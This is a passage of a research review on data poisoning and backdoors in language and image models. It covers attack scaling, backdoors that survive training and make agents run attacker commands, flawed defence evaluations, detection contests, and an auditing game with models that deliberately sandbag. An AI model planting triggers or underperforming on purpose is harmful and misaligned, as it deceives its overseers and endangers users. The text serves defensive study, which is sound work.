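attack success (worse answers) = quality score of the clean model − quality score with the trigger

The table compares the smallest and largest model in each series. Figures are averages over four targets, in points out of 100.

| Series | Parameters, billions | Mentions | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
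| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |

Fu and colleagues call the effect of size mixed, which fits the attack on mentions. But in the attack that makes answers worse, the larger model was more vulnerable in all six series. Across all 22 models, the Spearman correlation between size and attack success, calculated here from their published scores, is about 0.4 for mentions and 0.7 for worse answers. The second correlation may be higher partly because a model that normally gives better answers has more quality to lose.

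The choice of trigger could matter more than model size. The attack raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that mentioned Tesla by only 5.6 percentage points with the trigger "What do you think?", but by 96.6 points with "SUDO". A trend across model sizes based on a single trigger may therefore partly reflect how well that trigger works on each model. In PoisonForge, which varied the attack's design much more widely, size made little difference.

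### A constant number of poisoned documents

Larger models usually train on more data, so the extra clean data might dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the data with model size, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

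An attack counted as working if the trigger raised perplexity by 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

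In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success of Phantom Transfer, however, depended on the share of poison. Its poison looks like ordinary text and has no fixed trigger in the main tests. A possible explanation, not yet tested, is that the model has to learn a faint pattern spread over many examples instead of memorising one conspicuous association.

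The findings of Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues are compatible because the two studies held different things constant. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same 5,000 examples, so only the model changed. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, larger models also had more clean data. If larger models learn faster from each poisoned document but clean data dilutes the poison, the two effects could roughly cancel. However, changing the amount of clean data alone made little difference, which suggests that size itself may matter little for an attack this simple.

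If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, large models are easier targets, because a bigger collection of web pages offers more places to insert 250 documents. A filter that removes 99% of the poison may also still fail if the attacker can submit a hundred times as many poisoned documents.

### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison with no trigger, which makes a language model worse in general. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule:

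damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The perplexity here is on clean text, so lower is better. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

Both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage at a given poisoning rate, but a higher a means that damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. Whether larger models are more vulnerable may therefore depend on the rate. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 10 and a = 1.5. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the damage is 10% for the small model and about 32% for the large one. At 1% the two are equal, and at 0.1% the large model is damaged less.

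Halder and colleagues prove that under ordinary smooth conditions a would be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Their fitted values were not whole numbers, which they show can happen when rare examples carry much of the useful information and training uses only part of it. The proof covers a simplified form of linear regression, and applying it to language models requires assumptions they have not established. They also used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies, and their law does not cover the ASR.

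### Whether backdoors survive later training

Language models learn from general text in a long first stage called pretraining. Before release, developers train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, usually on more carefully selected data. A backdoor from pretraining matters only if it survives this further training.

Souly and colleagues tested only part of the process. They planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data. The ASR slowly fell over at least 1,700 further steps. Backdoors planted in different ways all started with an ASR near 100% but faded at different speeds, so the initial ASR did not predict how long they would last.

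Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

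The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the more effective kind of poison in the largest model. One trigger was text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and the other was a rare string that the attacker has to insert.

| After | Natural trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
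| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It rose after subsequent training on clean data, so a test right after pretraining would have missed most of the danger.

These figures are not comparable with most others, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. A model that produced the command in only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. The measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger many times, but it exaggerates the risk of a single encounter.

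Persistence increased with model size. With the natural trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three trained on the same amount of data, so dilution can't explain the difference. The range of sizes is narrow, however, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

The largest poisoned models scored about as well on ordinary tasks as an unpoisoned model, so these scores did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. At the end of training, they produced exactly the right command in 11.5% of test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

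The backdoor was much weaker at lower doses. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final attack success rate was 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to make a model produce gibberish. Even if the number needed is nearly constant across model sizes for one simple behaviour, it may be much higher for a behaviour that has to survive later training.

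### The missing test of defences

Nobody appears to have run Ren and colleagues' test on defences against poisoning. It would need several dozen models of varying ability from different developers, each with a never-poisoned twin to provide the capability score. The tester would apply the same attacks and defences to every model, with equal tuning effort, once with a fixed number of poisoned examples and once with a fixed share. The attacks would have to work on every undefended model. The tester would then correlate capability separately with the ASR without a defence and with the amount by which each defence reduces it. More capable models could be easier both to poison and to repair, and a single correlation with the final ASR would hide both effects.

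## Authors' own results, replications and tests run by outsiders

Most defences against poisoning are tested by their inventors, who choose the attacks, run the code and decide which results to publish. The figures given so far for BaDLoss, SAGE, PAM, Potion and OrthoPurify, for instance, all come from those defences' own designers.

Inventors can get flattering results without being dishonest. They think first of the attacks they built their defence to stop, and they choose which rivals to compare it with and which measurements to report. They are more likely to look for a bug after a disappointing result than after a good one. They also gain little from breaking their own defence, because a defence that fails is hard to publish. Even those who try to break it may not try hard enough, as outsiders showed when they attacked SVD-GCN.

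Inventors' tests of their own defences still have some value, because inventors usually know the best settings and have no reason to exaggerate a weakness. This makes it easy to believe Alex and colleagues when they concede that an informed attacker could get past BaDLoss.

### What 183 papers reported

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The table gives approximate shares for the two kinds of conference.

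| Share of papers that | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| considered an adaptive attacker | 55% | 67% |
| reported the attack success rate (ASR) | 65% | 80% |
| reported clean accuracy | 48% | 39% |

Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy. For some this was reasonable, because a defence that only detects backdoors doesn't change the model. But the figures imply that at least 41% of the papers at security conferences reported the attack success rate without clean accuracy, and the attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a defence that changes the model.

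Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, for example how visible the trigger was or how much the poisoned examples stood out inside the network. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most papers left out the effect on clean models, though later ones mentioned it more often.

Many of the tests also used old attacks and defences. The newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021, and so is Anti-Backdoor Learning, the newest of the five defences that inventors most often chose for comparison. Using older defences makes it easier to compare papers with one another, but older defences are also easier to outperform. A few papers included no comparison with another defence.

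Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, which contradicts their own count of 58%. They may have meant thorough tests, but their count covers only whether a paper considered such an attacker, not how strong the attack was. They also write in the introduction that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion that 73% were tested only on those two datasets. The introduction is probably right, since they also found that most papers used three datasets.

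Weak testing is an older problem in the wider field. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, all of which apply machine learning to tasks such as detecting malware. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped to settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of these mistakes. In 73% of the papers, the researchers relied at least partly on information they would not have in practice, much as BackdoorBench does when it tunes a defence with the attacker's trigger.

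Arp and colleagues also asked the papers' authors for their view. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers, and on average they saw 2.77 of the ten mistakes in their own work. The reviewers found more than that in every paper. They may have been too strict, but one would expect such a gap when people judge themselves.

### Rerunning published code

An outsider who wants to check a result first needs the code. About 80% of the papers in Abad and colleagues' survey came with code, but published code doesn't always run. Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tried to reproduce 35 machine-learning defences. Some protect against poisoning and others against privacy leaks, model theft or unfair decisions, so the results describe defences in general:

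- 11 had no public code.
- 4 were for tables of data, and the study covered only images.
- 6 had bugs that Sharma and colleagues could not fix.
- 14 ran and came within 3% of the published results.

Sharma and colleagues' 14 successes are 40% of all the defences but 70% of the 20 they tried to run. The exclusions do not show that any published result was wrong. The 14 successes may not all have been exact, because the team also mentions two tools that gave consistent results in new conditions without matching the original figures.

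A successful rerun makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke or a misprint, but it repeats any mistake in the original test. A defence that its inventor tested only on BadNets will do well on BadNets again. Xu and colleagues traced the two claims of no lost accuracy to a training schedule. Those claims would probably have passed a rerun, since the published code did raise accuracy on the benchmark's own models.

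Outsiders learn more when they test something the inventor had no reason to try. Sharma and colleagues ran 11 of the defences in more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. Combining adversarial training with a method that removes backdoors after training made at least one of the measures they tracked more than 2% worse, which tests of either defence alone would not have shown.

### One line of code

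Outsiders who read the code may also find that the test itself is faulty. One case comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a finished model. SABRE, a defence that processes each input before the model classifies it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its inventors reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one faulty line of the evaluation code.

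The attacks use the gradient to determine how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The faulty line replaced the true gradient of SABRE's processing step with a crude estimate. Researchers use such estimates when a step has no usable gradient, but this step had one, so the estimate weakened the attack unnecessarily. When Carlini removed it, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of seven.

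The published results contained warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, the model's accuracy was 83.57% with no attack and 95.68% under a strong one. In another test, accuracy was about 93% against an attacker allowed to turn every image solid grey. The inventors also understated the strength of adversarial training, a rival defence, reporting that attacks on MNIST beat it over 70% of the time when the correct figure was about 11%.

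SABRE's inventors then revised the code three times, and Carlini found a serious fault in each version. One revision rounded the pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from successful attacks. On MNIST this version held attacks to 21%, but rounding the pixels without SABRE would have held them to 13%. Against the last version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 4%. This account comes from Carlini, SABRE's critic, but the code changes are short enough for anyone to check.

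Tests of poisoning defences can fail in the same way. If a bug weakens the attack, the attack success rate (ASR) falls and the defence seems to work. Measuring the ASR on an undefended model catches some of these bugs, but it misses any that affect only the defended model, as SABRE's did.

### Outsiders make mistakes too

DEEPSEC was a platform for comparing defences against adversarial examples. Its developers reimplemented many published attacks and defences to test them all in the same way. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, examined its code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

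DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for one simple attack, but Carlini got 66% when he ran his own version on the same model. The developers prepared every attack on an undefended model and then reused it on the defended ones, so no attack took account of the defence. They ranked defences by their average result over all attacks instead of their worst, and they reported no margins of error. When Carlini ran one of their attacks 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the published differences meaningless.

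Weak attacks made every defence look better, but not all of these flaws favoured the defences. The developers trained the model for adversarial training for 20 epochs instead of 83, and wrongly concluded that a weaker form of the method was better.

A bad result from an outsider may be the outsider's fault, and Alex and colleagues' adaptation of Anti-Backdoor Learning may be an example. Carlini recommends that anyone who reimplements a method compare the new version with an existing one. If the two give different results under the original conditions, the new version is not yet fit for judging the method.

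### Withheld models in the TrojAI programme

Inventors can also fit a defence to a public test without meaning to, by keeping the changes that raise the score. Test organisers can limit this by keeping the test models secret. The largest effort of this kind is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its methods and results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

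Contracted research teams built backdoor detectors, and a separate test group that included NIST trained the models for testing them. The group made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from recognising images to finding malware. In each round it published some of the models, identified which had backdoors, and withheld the rest. The teams sent in their detectors as packaged programs, and the test group ran them on the withheld models, using machines with no internet access, and returned a score. Because the teams never received the withheld models, they also couldn't find the backdoors by hand.

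A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it might slowly fit its detector to the withheld models by watching the score. Most rounds therefore had two withheld sets. Teams saw their scores on the test set, while the test group kept a holdout set to check for such fitting.

The test group ran the detectors from a round in February 2021 on the public models and on two withheld sets, the test set and the holdout set. One team's first version did badly. Its next three did very well on the public models but poorly on the withheld ones. The fifth did worse on the public models but better on both withheld sets, well enough to meet the round's target. If all the models had been public, the team might have stopped at one of the versions that didn't work. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the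 leaderboard.

Success in one round often didn't carry over to the next. One detector did well on the image classifiers of the third round but poorly on those of the second and fourth. Results also depended on the task. For a detector that uses statistics of the models' weights, its developers report an AUROC of 0.99 in two malware rounds, 0.72 in a third and 0.75 for models that locate objects in pictures. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

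Testing on withheld models misses the same weaknesses as testing on public ones if both sets were made the same way. In a 2024 round on language models, the testers used a backdoored model only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores on the 12 withheld models. When the testers ran these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors that they had left out of the round, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

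An accidental flaw in data collection can also affect both sets. Arp and colleagues tested a well-known malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When all the apps came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%, because it had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Testing on apps held out from the first collection would not have exposed the problem, since they would have come from the same stores.

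### Repairs that barely beat doing nothing

TrojAI later asked teams to repair models as well as detect backdoors. The test group scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in ASR ÷ ASR before the repair) × (accuracy after the repair ÷ accuracy before it)

For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor counts as 1. For language models, the group used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The table shows six of the seven entries on the leaderboard in late 2024. The ASR is averaged over the models with backdoors, and the other figures are averaged over all the models.

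| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| Third (example entry) | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Fifth | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| Sixth | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| Seventh | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

A fidelity of 0.52 is only about 0.09 higher than a program would score by changing nothing. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean and that the backdoors in the others worked about 80% of the time before any repair. A program that changed nothing would have a perfect score on the clean models and zero on the rest, for an average of 9 ÷ 21, or about 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored below that. The sixth entry had the lowest ASR, but its models did no better than guessing on MMLU.

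Results were better for image classifiers, where one team reports a fidelity of 0.97 for its own method. The team first trained it on 288 other models, half of them with known backdoors, and few defenders would have such a collection.

### Contests to find the trigger

Other contests ask for the trigger itself. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the outputs but the triggers for only 20 of them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the two measures used for scoring:

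- **Recall** is how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones, judged by shared runs of words or word pieces.
- **REASR** is how often the submitted triggers produce the target output.

The organisers ranked contestants by the average of REASR and recall. According to a contestant's account in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entries had a REASR close to 1.0, but the best recall was about 0.17, and random guesses scored 0.14. An entry with a REASR of 1.0 and a recall of 0.14 would have scored 0.57 overall even if its author had learned nothing about the planted triggers.

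Contestants had found other strings that produced the same outputs as the planted triggers. A defender working alone would see that these strings work and might well stop searching. Training the model to ignore them could then leave the real triggers working. The organisers discovered the mistake only because they had the list of planted triggers.

A contest on backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests had a similar result. *Competition Report* (2024) lists the scores for one of the models, where a lower score means a stronger trigger. The planted trigger scored −12.0, the best entry −7.0, and the model with no trigger 2.7, so the best entry had about two thirds of the planted trigger's effect, although the two triggers looked nothing alike. In a contest on models that write computer code, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the organisers withhold more of the answers. Contestants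 develop their methods on a model with five known triggers, and the organisers test them on models with dozens of secret ones.

Contest organisers may also include triggers that a defence's inventor would not have chosen. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a method that reconstructs a trigger from an image classifier and turns it into a recognisable picture. Its developers designed it mainly for patches and entered it in a contest where 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. On average, 59% recognised the four patches. For four triggers that change the texture of the whole image, the figure was 12.5%, the same as guessing. FEUD still came second, because most of its rivals also did badly on textures.

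### Blind audits and weak attacks

A blind audit also gives the tester an opponent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepares several language models, and a blue team must work out which ones deliberately underperform on tests. A password restores an altered model's full ability, so the password works much like a trigger.

The teams first played a trial game with three unmodified models and two altered ones. The blue team had 40 person-hours to examine how the five models did on eight tasks. The trial was meant to test whether the handover worked and whether information leaked between the teams, and the red team made only a token effort to hide its changes. Catching both altered models would therefore have been little evidence that the blue team could catch a determined attacker. Even by guessing, a blue team that knew two models were altered would pick the right pair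 one time in ten. The final game was harder because the harmless models also had odd behaviours, so the blue team could not just flag anything strange.

The same caution applies to every outside test. The person who gains from a good result no longer chooses the attacks or what to report, but outsiders may still use weak attacks. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early TrojAI rounds used simple attacks, and they leave triggers that adapt to the defence largely to future research. In a round on Android malware, however, the test group looked for attacks that would be hard for existing detectors. The best detector it tried had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest attack.

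An inventor who spends a month trying to break a defence may provide better evidence than an outsider who spends an afternoon testing it against BadNets. A contest could get the same effort from outsiders by publishing the defence in full and offering a cash prize for breaking it, a reward that inventors lack.

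## Expert ratings of evidence and observations from deployed systems

Few people choosing a defence will rerun its tests. They are more likely to consult a list of recommended measures, a survey of experts or an official report. Readers of these documents easily confuse how often people recommend a measure, how effective experts think it is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how well it works.

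### How often people recommend a measure

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures for reducing AI risks from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. The data governance group has 57 measures, from seven of the documents. It covers data quality, privacy and the removal of harmful content, but its definition doesn't mention poisoned data, so the count doesn't show how often anyone recommends a defence against poisoning.

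The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. One document from NIST and one from the British government together supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%, while a California bill supplied ten. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears may not reflect its importance, and they did not evaluate whether any of the measures work.

### How effective experts think it is

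Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Depending on the kind of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents would be effective. Uuk and colleagues did not include data curation among their eight priority measures. In Saeri and colleagues' database, by contrast, data governance has nearly twice as many entries as incident reporting.

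The survey defined data curation as filtering out high-risk content and maintaining data quality. Several experts thought it would help against bias, while others doubted that it would protect elections or infrastructure. Some objected that a model might infer dangerous knowledge from harmless data. That objection hardly applies to backdoors, because a model can't infer an attacker's arbitrary trigger from clean data. The experts' opinions about filtering harmful content are therefore weak evidence of how well filtering works against poisoning.

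Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. The assumption is reasonable for comparing policies, but it leaves out the main uncertainty about a poison filter, which is whether it finds the poison. Only a quarter of the experts they approached took part, and just 7.9% of participants worked in industry.

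O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts which areas of research deserve more money. The experts rated only areas they knew, by agreeing or disagreeing with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
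- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that had enough answers. The table shows the top area and four that relate to poisoning.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
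| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36 |
| Auditing and filtering data at scale | 4.00 | 3.50 | 38 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |

The exact rank of defences against poisoning and backdoors means very little, because only four people rated them. If one person had scored their importance a point higher, they would have ranked joint 28th, and if that person had scored it a point lower, they would have ranked 43rd.

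Neither statement is about whether existing defences work. A high tractability score could mean that they work badly and that money would improve them, while a problem researchers have already solved should score low. Both surveys closed before Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result, which might have changed some answers.

### How strong the evidence is

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. It distinguishes between whether a safeguard is used and whether it is effective. For example, nearly all leading models have gone through adversarial training against harmful requests, but attackers keep finding requests that work.

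Their table of technical safeguards has no separate entry for defences against poisoning. It includes data curation, but again as the removal of harmful material. They treat poisoning mainly as a threat. They write that the practical feasibility of tampering, which means interfering with a model's development to change its later behaviour, "has not been established". Some of the researchers they cite expect hidden objectives to become harder to detect as models improve, and others expect ordinary security to be enough.

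In a November 2025 update to the report's first edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite the 250-document result and suggest that such an attack could need far fewer resources than a robust defence. This may well be right, but it is an inference, because Souly and colleagues measured only what an attack needs.

The update, like the 2026 report, marks some references with an asterisk. In the update, this means that an AI company published the source, or that at least half of a preprint's authors work for a for-profit AI company. The asterisks help readers spot a commercial interest, but they don't reflect how careful a study was. A preprint with 40% of its authors from AI companies gets no asterisk. Neither does an academic's test of their own defence, although inventors testing their own work is the more common problem in research on poisoning.

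### Grading evidence as doctors do

Medicine has a more formal system, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to state how confident they are in a result, on a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. They start from the study design: evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. They then lower the grade by one or two levels for each serious weakness. Applied to defences against poisoning, the main weaknesses would be:

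- **Bias:** the way the test was run favours one result, for instance because the inventor chose the attacks or tuned the defence using the real trigger.
- **Inconsistency:** the defence stops an attack on one dataset but not on another, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the test measured something other than the claim, such as small images when the claim is about language models.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few trials to rule out a much higher attack success rate.

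Under GRADE, reviewers may also lower the grade of evidence because of publication bias, which arises when unfavourable results stay unpublished. They may raise the grade of observational evidence, for instance when an effect is very large.

Reviewers of medical evidence grade each outcome separately. There can be high-quality evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but low-quality evidence that it prevents strokes. Under the same rule, reviewers of poisoning defences would grade protection and accuracy separately, whereas a single score such as the DER combines them.

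### A worked rating

No official version of GRADE exists for poisoning defences, so this example is illustrative and its results are invented. A research group publishes a purification defence and tests it on CIFAR-10 with one architecture and three standard attacks, running each attack five times. The average attack success rate (ASR) falls from 98% to 2%, and clean accuracy falls from 94% to 93%. The results are similar for all three attacks.

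These are controlled experiments, so each claim starts at high. The table shows how many levels a reviewer might deduct.

| Claim about image classifiers | Bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence stops triggers from working | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Low |
| The defence removes backdoors | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Very low |
| The defence costs about one point of accuracy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Low |

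All three claims lose one level for bias because the defence's inventors chose the attacks and settings. The first loses another because the tests used only small images, one architecture and attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence. The second loses two more for indirectness, since a low attack success rate (ASR) shows that a backdoor is inactive but not that it has been removed. The third loses one more because every model in the test had been poisoned, so the test doesn't show how much the defence would harm a clean model's performance.

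An outsider then runs the published code on the same attacks and gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%. When the outsider briefly retrains the repaired models on a few poisoned examples (the retuning test), the ASR returns to 90%. Matching models that were never poisoned reach only 4% after the same defence and retraining.

| Claim about image classifiers | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|
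| The defence stops triggers from working | Low | Moderate |
| The defence removes backdoors | Very low | Contradicted |
| The defence costs about one point of accuracy | Low | Low |

The first grade rises even though the defence has failed a test, because someone with no stake in the result has now confirmed the low ASR. They did not report accuracy, so the third grade stays the same.

A reviewer should grade the opposite of the second claim, that the defence leaves backdoors which brief retraining can restore, rather than just lower the second claim's grade. "Very low" would mean that the evidence leaves the question almost open, but there is now good evidence that the claim is false. The opposite claim might receive "moderate", with one level deducted because the tests covered only small images and one architecture.

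A rating can be no more reliable than the tests it is based on. The reviewer deducted two levels from the second claim because they knew that backdoors can lie dormant. Before researchers had shown this, a reviewer might have deducted only one level and graded the claim "low", the same grade as the first claim. A panel of 50 reviewers would not have done better, because averaging their ratings evens out individual differences but doesn't supply a missing test.

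Tests can also look consistent because they share a fault. If several papers reused BackdoorBench's undertrained models and reported that a defence did not reduce accuracy, a reviewer might count them as independent studies that agree, even though the same faulty setting produced each result.

### Known cases of poisoning

Observations from deployed systems avoid the artificial conditions of a benchmark, but there are few of them. Besides the attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, NIST lists two well-known cases. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. In the other, attackers submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make the service misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems learned from material that the public sent them, which made them easy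 to attack.

More recent reports describe organised campaigns. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless, which would be an availability attack. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the Reddit group r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. It also reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

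The number of followers is evidence of interest in poisoning but not of success at it. The false search summary was a real success, but the attack may not have involved training data. Search summaries usually draw on web pages that the system looks up when someone asks a question, so a false page can produce a false summary without changing the model, and filtering the training data would not prevent this.

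*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tests this second route on three AI systems that carry out research tasks and could find poisoned data while doing so. The attack worked on all three systems and with every prompt tested. Poisoned statistics appeared in their work at rates from 46% to 77%. The systems sometimes noticed that the data had not been peer-reviewed and left it out. But much of their apparent resistance came from never retrieving the data, because their search terms were too simple or too complicated. Anyone who looked only at the conclusions could have mistaken these failed searches for a defence against poisoning.

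Other publications describe what attackers could do. Reese and colleagues call poisoning of web-scale training data "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". An attacker who gains control of one of a dataset's sources can change what later users download. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Such work helps developers decide what to guard against, but it doesn't show how often attackers try these methods or how often existing defences stop them.

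### What developers disclose and officials ask for

Developers could fill part of this gap by publishing tests of their own data defences. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Many also describe security measures to stop outsiders from accessing the model's weights. These measures help protect the weights from direct edits, but they would not stop a poisoned web page from entering the training data.

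The disclosures that exist are hard to check. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues add that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards. An outsider usually can't calculate a filter's effect on the ASR from such documents, let alone its effect on accuracy. Developers may have good reasons for secrecy, since a full description of a filter would help attackers evade it. Confidential tests by an outside auditor would avoid that problem.

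Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly recommends better processes and more openness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risk assessment, information security and reports of serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and China has updated its AI safety framework. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge how such rules affect actual risks. Reese and colleagues, writing for a US government programme, recommend making the security of web-scale datasets a priority. Following such advice may well make poisoning harder, but compliance is evidence only of a developer's procedures, and measuring the protection they provide requires testing.

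### Why silence is weak evidence

A lack of reported poisonings is weak evidence that a developer's models are protected, because successful attacks may go unnoticed. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and even then users may take a strange answer for an ordinary mistake. The developer may never trace that mistake to the training data, or may trace it and not report it.

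A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that n attacks have succeeded and that each has the same independent chance d of being discovered and made public. Then:

probability that the public hears of none = (1 − d)^n

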